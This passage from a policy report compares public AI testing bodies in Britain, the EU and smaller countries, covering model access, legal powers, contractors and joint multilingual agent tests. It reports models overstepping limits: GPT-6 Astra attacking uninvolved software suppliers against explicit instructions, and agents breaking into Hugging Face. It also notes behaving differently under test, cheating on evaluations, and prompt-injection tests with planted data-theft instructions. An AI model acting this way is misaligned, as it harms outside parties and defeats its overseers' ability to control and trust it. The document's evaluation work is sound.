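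UK AISI already used finer network controls in its other evaluations. It had accepted the risk of open access with earlier, less capable models and did not revisit that decision soon enough. This mistake is easy to make, because a set-up that has caused no trouble for a year looks safe until a new model arrives. Containment therefore needs regular work from people who could otherwise be running tests, and a small agency may be tempted to do too little of it.

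The institute disclosed the incident itself, notified the people affected, and began checking its past evaluations for similar behaviour. It also plans an outside review by METR, although the two were still discussing its scope. The review would be a useful check, since the institute otherwise decides what the public learns about its own mistake. British law also does not require developers to report such incidents.

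### When the institute and OpenAI disagreed

OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as better behaved than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, OpenAI reported in its launch announcement that Sol went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases and Astra in none. OpenAI also reported in the system card, its safety report on Astra, that the model received about half as many warnings for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks.

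UK AISI found the opposite in its own test. It gave a pre-release version of Astra hacking tasks in a fully simulated environment, again with the cyber classifiers off, and recorded whether the model attacked software suppliers that were not part of the task. Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. It sometimes did so even when the instructions stated the limits explicitly, as Futurum's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports.

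Both sets of results could be accurate. UK AISI counted completed attacks, so its figures reflect ability as well as willingness. Sol completed attacks 6.3% of the time, but it may have tried more often and failed because it was a weaker hacker. OpenAI's tests also used different tasks, and a model that suspects a test may behave better in one set-up than in another. But Astra, the more capable model, was more likely to carry out an attack nobody requested, which matters to anyone deciding whether to give it access to a company's network.

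OpenAI included the independent findings in its system card but left them out of the launch announcement, as Socket points out. People who read only the announcement would have seen the 0% without those findings. OpenAI released Astra in early September, and there is no public sign that the institute's result delayed the release or changed its terms. UK AISI published its own account later that month.

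UK AISI's test revealed a failure that OpenAI's headline figure did not show, but the institute could run the test only because OpenAI had provided the model early and without its usual filters.

### Who can withhold a model

Developers promised governments early access to their models at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* cites press reports that, in the spring of 2024, three of the four major developers had not given UK AISI the pre-release access it requested to their latest models. Rowe's *MPs on AI* says a parliamentary committee called on the next government to name any developers that had refused.

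Access then improved. Narayan said in August 2026 that Britain was the only country besides the US with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*. UK AISI had no new legal powers, so the improvement supports its view that goodwill can bring results. By then the institute was also more useful to developers, because it had a larger team and a record of finding flaws they could fix.

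Within weeks of the arrangement, Anthropic did not give UK AISI its Mythos 5.1 model, saying it was available only to organisations in the US. The White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from the institute until American officials had reviewed them, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that an American official said the government wanted to secure US systems first and called this its policy for every new frontier model. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reports that Anthropic had declined to submit a model twice within a month.

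British officials played down the damage. In LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*, a Cabinet Office spokesperson pointed out that UK AISI had tested Astra before its release the previous week. But the loss was more serious than one missing model, because UK AISI had learned that a foreign government could stop a willing developer from sharing its models.

In October, after weeks of talks with the American government and the companies, Narayan announced that the institute had regained access to the latest models. LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns* calls this a reversal of the White House ban. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* reports that the talks took place at the United Nations in New York and at a meeting of AI developers hosted by the King in Scotland.

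Narayan named Google's Gemini 4 Argon as one of the models under test but did not give a full list, so the public doesn't know whether Mythos 5.1 is among them. Asked whether the access would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", as The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports.

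### Cooperation or legal powers

UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told MPs in September that "trusted relationships" let the institute test models that represent major advances across the industry. As a trusted partner, the institute can switch off filters that ordinary customers cannot, and it says it talks to developers every day. It also has a research agreement with Google DeepMind.

A law could require a developer to hand over a finished model, but it would be harder to require the company's engineers to help outsiders get the best performance from an early version. A resentful developer could technically comply by handing over the model a few days before launch, with poor documentation. Britain also has limited leverage over American companies. It could forbid them to sell an untested model in the UK, but some might simply delay their UK launch, and a British law could not override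 a White House order.

The events of 2024 and September 2026 show the weakness of relying on goodwill. This reliance could also make the institute cautious about publishing criticism, although its reports on Astra and Mythos 5 suggest it has not been very cautious so far.

British governments have considered legislation for some time. An earlier plan would have made companies' voluntary commitments binding and turned the institute into an arm's-length body, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's legislative strategy for AI right*. That would have given it more distance from ministers. But Parliament has passed no such law. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether the institute would get statutory powers, the minister pointed to existing regulators, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025).

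In November 2026 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee proposed an AI Safety and Security Bill. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* summarises the plan. A new regulator, separate from UK AISI, could require independent checks of developers' safety claims, pause dangerous training and block releases. UK AISI would supply technical evidence, and ministers would decide how much risk to accept.

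Keeping the regulator separate would let UK AISI continue working closely with developers without having to punish them. Some conflict would remain, since a developer might share less with the institute if its findings could lead the regulator to block a release. A legal minimum of access would help, because developers could not respond to a bad result by withholding all access. They could still offer more than the minimum in return for advice.

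Narayan has said the government will legislate wherever necessary. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, replied that his October plans contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers, according to IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

### Other ties to the companies

UK AISI is part of a government that also wants investment from the companies whose models the institute tests. The February 2025 press release that announced the institute's new name also announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI for economic growth. A minister who hopes a company will build a data centre or make a large investment may not welcome a damaging report on that company.

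The new AI Biosecurity Lab raises a similar problem. The British government plans to spend £100 million on it, while OpenAI and Anthropic will together provide up to £200 million in resources, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026). techUK describes these resources as model credits and access. The credits probably cost the companies much less than their face value, and the lab would need the models anyway. But the lab might lose the credits after a dispute with the companies.

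People also move from government to AI companies. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, took a global lobbying role at Anthropic while planning to stay on as chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research. In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), committee chair Chi Onwurah called this a clear conflict of interest. Clifford's move shows that someone can advise on AI policy at the top of government and then represent a company that the policy affects. It is not evidence that UK AISI's test results are biased, because he was not on its testing staff.

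UK AISI has more influence in government than many regulators do. On 30 November Burnham cited a letter from the institute when he warned MPs that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. The institute also told him that current safety techniques had significant limitations, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Burnham wants the G20 to agree on an AI compact in 2027.

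Parliament has had more trouble getting a meeting with the institute. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) complained to de Zoete that a request to meet the institute had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. The institute then offered a date during a parliamentary recess, when members would be away. Scheduling problems may explain the delay, but no law sets out what the institute owes Parliament or protects the institute's right to publish. A future prime minister who disliked its findings could stop their publication by instructing his own department.

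## The European Union: legal powers, outsourced tests and late standards

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has had the power under the EU's AI Act to demand access to a developer's model so that it can test it, and the Commission can fine a company that refuses. By early December the office had sent developers several sets of questions but had not announced any test of its own.

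### Two routes through the AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, treats general-purpose models and high-risk products differently. The AI Office supervises "providers", the companies that put general-purpose models on the European market. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), every provider must document certain information, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate the models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps).

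High-risk products include software that ranks job applicants and AI components in medical devices. National authorities enforce most of these rules. A provider normally shows that its product complies by following harmonised standards, which private standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Following a harmonised standard creates a legal presumption that the product meets the requirements the standard covers.

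Providers of most stand-alone products, such as hiring or credit-scoring software, can check their own compliance, which is close to a supplier's declaration as Carnahan and Phelps define it. Outside bodies must approve some products, including many medical devices, and some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical traits.

### What the AI Office can demand

Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission require a provider to hand over its technical documentation and any other information needed to check compliance. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes this power as the foundation of enforcement, because without it the AI Office can't know what a model can do or how the provider trained it. But a request for documents can produce only what the provider already knows and has recorded.

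The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the AI Office to test the model on two grounds. The office can test to check compliance if the information it obtained under Article 91 is insufficient. It can also test to investigate systemic risks, "in particular" after a formal alert from the Act's scientific panel. The words "in particular" suggest that the office can investigate a systemic risk without an alert, and it doesn't have to find the provider's documents insufficient first.

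The AI Office must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, before it tests a model. It may also hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about internal tests and safeguards. The Commission then sends the provider a request for access that states the legal basis, purpose, reasons and deadline, as well as the fines for refusing. The Commission can test the model with its own staff or appoint independent experts to do so. It can ask for access through an API (the interface that lets other software query a model) or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

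This wording is broad, but it doesn't mention a version of the model without safeguards or the raw chain of thought, both of which OpenAI gave METR in June. The Commission could argue that a version without safeguards is an appropriate technical means, and a court might have to decide. A provider must also supply the information requested, but the article does not require its engineers to help outsiders get the best performance from the model.

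Article 101 sets the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of the provider's annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore face a fine of €600 million. The Commission can fine providers for breaking the Act's rules on models, giving misleading or incomplete answers, or refusing access.

Corrective orders may be a bigger threat than fines. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) quotes Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam, who expects more corrective orders than large fines in the first year. The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to recital 164 of the Act, as quoted by Mishcon de Reya. Under Article 93 it can also tell a provider to reduce a particular systemic risk, but only if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised serious and substantiated concern. An office that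 cannot evaluate models convincingly would therefore have trouble using this power.

The Act does not guarantee access before release. It exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market. Developers may also withhold a model from European customers, and the Commission would then have little basis for demanding access. UK AISI has no legal powers but has often tested models before release.

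### Staff, money and contractors

The Commission has said that the AI Office has more than 125 staff, which is close to the minimum estimate for UK AISI. But that figure includes lawyers, economists, policy specialists and people who promote the use of AI in Europe. When the Commission set up the office in 2024, only one of its five units dealt with AI safety. The number of staff who could run a frontier evaluation is therefore probably much smaller.

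The AI Office turned to contractors for help. In July 2025 it invited bids for work worth €9.08 million, with a deadline of 25 August, as BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (2025) reports. The money comes from the Digital Europe Programme, the EU's fund for digital technology. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*, five of the six lots each cover one kind of risk:

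- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons
- cyber offence
- loss of control
- harmful manipulation
- "sociotechnical" risks, which arise from the way people and institutions use AI

The sixth lot is for software to run evaluations of AI agents. *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, a forum post urging safety organisations to bid, lists the CBRN lot at €1.8 million and the cyber lot at €2 million.

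For each risk, contractors hold workshops with the AI Office to work out how harm could happen and what level of model ability would be worrying. They then build tests for that ability, in addition to running existing benchmarks. The tender notice, the European Commission's *ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE ACT*, says these tools will be "private to the Commission". This should keep test items away from developers and let the Commission continue using the tools after the contracts end.

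A group led by FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, won the three-year CBRN lot. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* lists the research group GovAI as responsible for threat modelling, Nemesys Insights for knowledge of the weapons and Equistamp for evaluation engineering. SecureBio, which announced its selection in February (SecureBio, 2026), will write the biology tests, and SaferAI is also a member. The six organisations will share about €600,000 a year, which would pay for about two full-time specialists at IFP's estimate of what one costs CAISI, or perhaps three or four at lower European salaries.

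If the other contracts also last three years, the whole tender provides about €3 million a year, while UK AISI's budget is £60 million (roughly €70 million). The tender figure excludes the AI Office's own salaries and computing, but adding even a generous estimate of those would not close the gap. The contractors had been working for only about five months when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

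The contractors have other clients. SecureBio also won a contract from CAISI and has tested models for developers, including OpenAI. Testing many models helps a contractor write better tests, but working for developers creates a possible conflict of interest. EU procurement rules let the Commission reject bidders with conflicting professional interests. For formal evaluations under Article 92, the Act requires appointed experts to be independent of AI providers. A contractor qualified to build a test could therefore be ineligible to run it in a formal evaluation.

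The Commission can appoint those experts from the scientific panel, which has 60 independent experts, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. The Commission chose Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as Lead Scientific Adviser. Sixty part-time experts can judge whether a test is sound, warn the office about a model and perhaps join an evaluation, but they are unlikely to spend weeks on elicitation for every new model.

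Scientists at the Commission's own Joint Research Centre study how to decide whether a model poses systemic risk and how well benchmarks measure that risk. The Commission also paid €1.5 million for its *Pilot action for the establishment of future Union Testing Facilities in AI* (2025). In September 2026 the Commission said it was building secure environments for testing the most advanced models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which repeats reporting by the German technology site Heise.

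### The Code of Practice and outside evaluators

The Act requires providers to evaluate models with systemic risk, but doesn't expressly require outsiders to do it. The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can voluntarily follow to show compliance. According to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign. Companies that don't follow the Code must show in some other way that they meet the Act's requirements.

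Signatories to the Code agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate a model for systemic risks, in addition to running their own tests. The Code makes two exceptions. A company can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already gone through a full assessment. It can also skip the evaluation if it searched early and found no qualified evaluator, but it must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

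Without these two exceptions, a small update could require weeks of outside work, or a shortage of biologists could delay a harmless model. But the provider initially judges whether its new model is more dangerous than the old one, which is what an outside test would check. Providers also have little reason to want more qualified evaluators if a shortage excuses them from hiring one.

The Code also asks companies to give evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They say outside evaluators often have limited access, little information and too little time, which makes their results less reliable. A company could argue that a few days with the public version is appropriate, while a biologist who needs to test the model without its safeguards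 would disagree.

The AI Office has begun to define which evaluators count as qualified. At a workshop on 15 July 2026, it presented experts from 19 organisations with a proposal for scoring evaluators on their skills and independence. Evaluators should be free from the provider's "managerial, financial or operational influence", according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. A strict reading would exclude anyone the developer pays. A score can instead rate a firm that earns 5% of its income from one developer as more independent than a firm that earns 80%.

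These requirements apply to evaluators that developers hire. The European Commission's workshop invitation, *Call for participants* (2026), says they do not cover experts whom the Commission appoints under Article 92. The Commission also runs a Network of Evaluators, which includes research institutions, companies and public bodies and works on better test methods. The network grew out of a workshop with more than 70 organisations. It gives the office access to wide expertise, but some members may help shape methods that regulators will later apply to them or their clients.

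The office plans to hold an expert workshop in January 2027 on embedded evaluations, in which independent testers work at a developer for an extended period with access similar to an employee's. They could see internal models, monitoring systems and incident records, which are not available through an API. In its *Call for participants* for the workshop, the European Commission asks what evaluators should be free to publish, when a provider may redact or delay a report, and whether testers should rotate or wait before taking a job at the company. OpenAI's review of METR's report in June raised the same problem of who controls publication.

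Martino Lena (2026) notes in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that Hungary has proposed a more ambitious version, in which EU safety teams would work inside frontier labs. Lena argues that access alone is not enough, because developers still partly decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing. She wants a public taxonomy that would make companies disclose these choices as decisions. METR's three possible scores for GPT-5.6 Sol, which differed only in the treatment of cheating, support her point.

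### The first months of enforcement

The Commission had little hands-on access to frontier models before its powers took effect. OpenAI offered access to GPT-5.5 Cyber on its own initiative. The Commission's four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos had not led to access when The Decoder published *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. A Commission spokesperson would not say whether it had formally asked for the model.

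The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed the requests in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mätzler's date is probably more reliable because his company represents providers in the EU.

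More than 30 companies received requests, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). Many concerned copyright and missing summaries of training content, while others covered safety, security, monitoring after release and the use of independent evaluators. The office called them "simple" requests. Mondaq explains that, for some AI systems, the Act does not oblige a provider to answer a simple request. Article 91, which covers models, contains no such exemption, and Lawfare says providers that fail to respond face fines.

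The office was studying the companies' replies when it sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic on 6 November. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the office asked how many incidents had happened, which models were involved and which incidents took place in Europe. The Commission also asked how the companies had changed their safety practices, and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

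Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture. It had learned of some incidents from the press. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. Questionnaires can't reveal behaviour that a company has not noticed, but an outside test or access to the monitoring logs might.

Developers could also dispute whether the Act covers the incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act's rules extend to models that escape while a company is testing them. The exemption for testing before release favours the companies, but the Commission's 2025 guidelines say a model's life cycle begins with its main training run, so a provider's duties to manage systemic risk would start well before release. OpenAI and Anthropic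 reported incidents, which suggests they would rather cooperate than argue the point for now.

The office has reasonable grounds for beginning with questions, because it needs to know what tests a company has done before it decides what to repeat, and a badly prepared evaluation could fail in court. But campaigners worry that the questions will replace tests. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three organisations call on the EU to follow its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also say the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, so the EU should be able to check claims about computing power and evaluation results.

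Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably set the tone for years. SaferAI belongs to the group that holds the Commission's CBRN contract, so it could benefit from more evaluations, although it knows the work well. The Commission has political reasons to be cautious. In July, when it announced an €890 million fine on Google under another digital law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened to retaliate. Most frontier developers are American, so a forced evaluation could provoke a similar response.

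Reports and complaints can help the AI Office decide what to investigate. Employees and contractors can report problems anonymously through a whistleblower tool, and businesses that build on another company's model can complain about its provider. According to Help Net Security, the general complaints tool does not cover the duties of model providers. Customers and researchers therefore have no equivalent route, although they can still write to the office.

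### The committee that writes the standards

For high-risk products, the dependence on industry begins before testing, with the writing of standards. The Commission asked two private associations, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards on subjects such as risk management, accuracy, cybersecurity and data quality. Their members are the national standards bodies of 34 European countries, including Britain's BSI, since membership is not limited to EU countries.

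CEN and CENELEC gave the work to a joint committee, JTC 21, which they set up in 2021. Each national body forms its own committee of interested people and sends delegates to JTC 21. The national bodies also nominate experts, who write the drafts in working groups and try to reach consensus. European organisations representing trade unions, consumer groups and small businesses can take part and comment, but only the national bodies vote on the finished standard.

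In *Bias baked in* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, found that 55% of the 143 committee members it counted came from companies or consultancies. The figure combines engineers at large technology companies with independent consultants, some of whom may work for public bodies. It also doesn't measure influence, since one expert who writes most of a draft can matter more than ten who attend occasionally. Still, companies are unlikely to be short of representation when they and consultants hold a majority.

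Defenders of the system reply that people in industry have the knowledge needed to write the standards. An engineer who has built a hiring tool knows how it fails, and a standard written without such people might demand measurements nobody can make. Defenders also point out that companies cannot vote on standards. National bodies vote after consulting their members, and larger countries' votes carry more weight. Before a standard takes legal effect, the Commission checks whether it satisfies the law.

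These are good reasons to include industry engineers, but voting by national delegations is a weaker safeguard than it seems. Working groups settle much of a standard's content long before the final vote, and the people with time to attend are often those whose employers pay them to. A multinational can also join the committees of several countries through its local offices. A consumer group with one AI specialist cannot follow every draft. More public money for such groups would help, as would government engineers who could write the sections on testing.

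The standards matter because choices in them that look technical can affect whether a product passes. If a standard for hiring software let each provider choose how to measure bias and what level is acceptable, a company could pick a measure on which its product does well and still comply fully. Fixing the measure and the test data in the standard, as NIST does for face recognition, would remove that choice, but a single test might suit some jobs badly. The committee decides how to balance these concerns, and a national authority that later inspects the product has to start from the committee's decision.

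### Why the standards are late

The Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and wanted them by the end of April 2025. A European standard often takes around three years, so the schedule was tight. The EU adopted the final text of the AI Act only in 2024, so the committee spent its first year working on requirements that could still change.

The committee could not simply copy existing international standards. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, applies to an organisation's management, whereas the Act requires particular products to be safe and to respect fundamental rights. Engineers have long specified how much pressure a pipe must withstand, but they have much less experience specifying when software discriminates. The committee also had to reach consensus among people with different interests. It missed the deadline, and in October 2025 CEN and CENELEC agreed to shorten their approval procedure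 for the most delayed standards.

The high-risk rules were due to take effect on 2 August 2026 for most systems and on 2 August 2027 for those built into regulated products. The EU postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively in the AI Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026.

The Commission had originally proposed that the rules apply a set period after it confirmed that standards and other support were available, and no later than the same two dates. Under that plan, companies that wanted a longer delay would have had some reason to slow the committee's work. They gain less from doing so with fixed dates, because a provider without a standard would have to work out for itself how to meet the law. If the committee fails, the Commission can write its own "common specifications", but it would need technical staff to do so.

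The delay leaves the public less protected, because companies can continue to sell hiring or credit software without showing that it meets the Act's high-risk requirements, although older laws on discrimination and data protection still apply. But if the rules had applied on time without standards, companies would have produced thousands of self-assessments with no common method, and authorities would have had difficulty comparing them.

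### Compulsory access without enough testers

The two routes give very different answers to the five questions.

| Question | General-purpose model under Article 92 | High-risk product that its provider assesses |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the test? | The AI Office, partly with tools its contractors build | JTC 21 through its standards, and the provider |
| Who runs it? | The AI Office or experts appointed by the Commission | The provider |
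| Who pays? | The EU | The provider |
| Who controls access? | The provider, but it can be fined for refusing | The provider, unless an authority demands it |
| Who decides what is published? | The Commission, within confidentiality rules | Mostly the provider |

Article 92 makes the EU less dependent on developers for access. When the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from UK AISI, Britain could only negotiate. A company that refused the Commission access to a model already on sale in Europe would risk a fine, even if a foreign government had asked it to refuse. It could avoid that risk by not selling the model in Europe, but it would lose customers there.

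Without enough testers of its own, the Commission depends on contractors for methods and skill. This is better than depending on developers, because the Commission chooses the contractors, pays them and keeps the tools they build. Contractors also have less reason than a developer to want a model to pass. But the Commission needs staff who know enough to notice if a contractor writes an easy biology test or does too little elicitation. It also loses much of the skill when a contract ends and the contractor's staff leave.

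The AI Office could fix this without becoming as large as UK AISI. At IFP's cost per specialist, the €9.08 million that the Commission is spending on contractors over several years would fund about 30 in-house testers for a year. A team that size could repeat a sample of the contractors' and developers' tests, read the transcripts and adapt the private tests to new models. It would still need outside biologists and security experts for the most specialised work.

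The power to test models may be useful even if the Commission rarely uses it. A developer that knows the AI Office could test its model has a reason to keep good records and avoid exaggerated claims in its safety reports. This effect depends on whether developers think the office could evaluate a model competently, and so far the office has not given them an example.

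## Smaller national institutes and joint testing

Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Canada, Australia and France also have public bodies that test AI models. According to the British AI minister, the UK and US governments have early access to nearly every leading Western model, but none of these other bodies does. They mostly test models that anyone can already use, often in their own languages, and share some of the work through an international network.

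### Six institutes

Singapore placed its institute in the Digital Trust Centre, a research centre at Nanyang Technological University. Japan's institute is part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body that also works on cybersecurity. South Korea's is part of ETRI, a state electronics laboratory, and Canada's is part of the federal industry department.

France's National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) coordinates existing bodies instead of running a new laboratory. These bodies include the cybersecurity agency, the computing research institute Inria and the national metrology laboratory, LNE. French measurement specialists therefore help test models, whereas Britain's metrology laboratory, NPL, works separately from UK AISI.

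Australia joined the network's tests before it had an institute. The Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) says the country drew on researchers from Data61, part of the national science agency. Australia's new AI Safety Institute will monitor and test AI systems and exchange staff with UK AISI, according to ITPro's *UK and Australia agree to work more closely on AI security*.

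The table gives the funding each government announced for its institute. For staff, it uses estimates from *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) of how many people from each country co-wrote the network's July 2025 report. These are only a rough guide to how many specialists each country could spare.

| Country | Host | Money announced (year) | Authors in July 2025 (total staff unknown) | Tests run in the joint exercises |
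|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | University research centre | S$50 million for the whole centre (2022) | 12 | Safeguards in ten languages; AI agents |
| Japan | IT promotion agency | unknown | 3 | Safeguards in Japanese |
| South Korea | State electronics laboratory | unknown | 7 | Effects of model size and settings on agents |
| Canada | Industry department | C$50 million over five years (2024) | 9 | None recorded; it analysed others' results |
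| Australia | Industry department | A$29.9 million (2025) | 14 | Safeguards in Mandarin; agents' hacking ability |
| France | Several existing bodies | unknown | 6 | Agents, using a model it hosted itself |

These are initial amounts, and current budgets may differ. Canada's comes to C$10 million a year, or about US$7 million. At IFP's estimate of what each one costs CAISI, that would pay for about 20 specialists.

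### What a small institute can do without early access

Tests in a country's own language can reveal weaknesses that English tests miss. Japan's institute tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, with prompt injections, which are instructions slipped into a model's input to override its original ones. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the attacks worked on one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English, and on the other 33% of the time in Japanese and 23% in English.

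Native speakers can also check automated scoring. Japanese annotators read 400 answers from each of two models and found 81 unacceptable from one and 30 from the other. A language model that judged the same answers missed 40 of the 81 and 19 of the 30. It still agreed with the annotators at least 90% of the time, because most of the answers were harmless. A government that relied on the automated scores would have thought both models much safer than they were.

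Tests designed for one sector or country don't always need much computing. Adan and colleagues describe a speech recognition study by Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation, that used about 20 hours on high-end processors. In another study, a Spanish team used a single consumer-grade graphics card to test a model for reading fetal ultrasounds on scans of patients from five African countries. The African hospitals supplied the scans but did not design the test or analyse the results. Adan and colleagues conclude that the hospitals lacked expertise, institutional capacity and authority over the evaluation.

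A small institute can also test a complete product, such as a bank's customer service agent, including its data, tools and filters. It needs the bank's cooperation, but not early access to the model inside the product. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) notes that Singapore's institute has published advice on such tests. France's INESIA advises evaluators with few resources to first identify the decision a test will inform and what result would change it. It then advises starting with light tests and going deeper only if those find something.

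The results of all this work arrive after the developer has released the model, so they can't inform the decision to release it. They can still help a hospital choose a product or lead a developer to fix the next version.

### The international network

Institutes and offices from ten governments launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco on 21 November 2024 (mission statement, 2024). The members are Kenya, the UK, the US, the European Commission and the six countries in the table. India is not a member.

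The US, the UK and Singapore had already run a pilot that autumn. Singapore AISI's *A pilot testing exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* explains that the three countries' institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on three public benchmarks, two of which were probably too easy for leading models. The institutes accepted this because they wanted to learn how to run a test together. Their experts met weekly to coordinate.

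Larger exercises followed in February and July 2025. In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping "safety" from the name. The UK became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. At a meeting in Seoul in July 2026, the network presented its first guide to good practice, written mainly for private evaluators. Adan and colleagues found no joint exercise published between July 2025 and October 2026.

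### The exercise of July 2025

All ten members except the US took part in the third exercise. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two sets of tests on AI agents. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led those on hacking.

The fraud and leakage tests covered two unnamed models, a larger closed one (Model A) and a smaller open-weight one (Model B). The members started with 156 tasks in English and translated them into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin and Telugu. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless, but a file the agent had to read contained an instruction to steal data or money. The rest were harmless but easy to do unsafely, such as posting a list of tweets when one contained a password.

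The agents used simulated tools, so they could not hurt anyone outside the test. Singapore ran the main tests on Moonshot, its open-source testing software. People who knew each language then read the records and marked every task as pass or fail. Two other language models also marked the same records.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate, lowest to highest language | 33–57% | 14–35% |
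| Mean pass rate | 46% | 23% |

These rates measure more than safety. Agents also failed if they refused a harmless task or, in some of these tasks, could not work the tools. The differences between languages are also uncertain, because Singapore ran each task only once. With 156 tasks, a pass rate of 46% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. Model A passed 57.1% of tasks in English and 47.4% in Farsi, a difference of 15 tasks. If the two sets of results were independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in twelve.

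Canada's analysis of the Farsi results shows why it helps to have someone read the records. On harmless requests, including those with a hidden malicious instruction, both models did better in Farsi than in English. But the team saw many more failed tool calls in Farsi, and suspected that the models were worse at following the malicious instructions. The team expects models to become less safe in Farsi as their Farsi improves.

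### How the testers differed

Singapore ran the main fraud and leakage tests for everyone, so most of the disagreement was about how to interpret the results. Annotators sometimes disagreed about whether a record showed harm. Some gave nearly everything a pass or a fail, while others more readily marked a task as impossible to judge. The members also disagreed about whether some tasks were malicious, such as sending a patient's personal data to a doctor without removing the name.

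The judgements of the language models that judged the records differed from the human annotators' more often than in the earlier exercise. One model's judgements differed on 15–36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other's on 23–41%. Their judgements were usually more lenient than the human ones, though both models' were stricter in Mandarin. The models tended to do worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. In one task a user asked the agent to move money from stolen accounts to a personal one, and the judge models classed the request as harmless.

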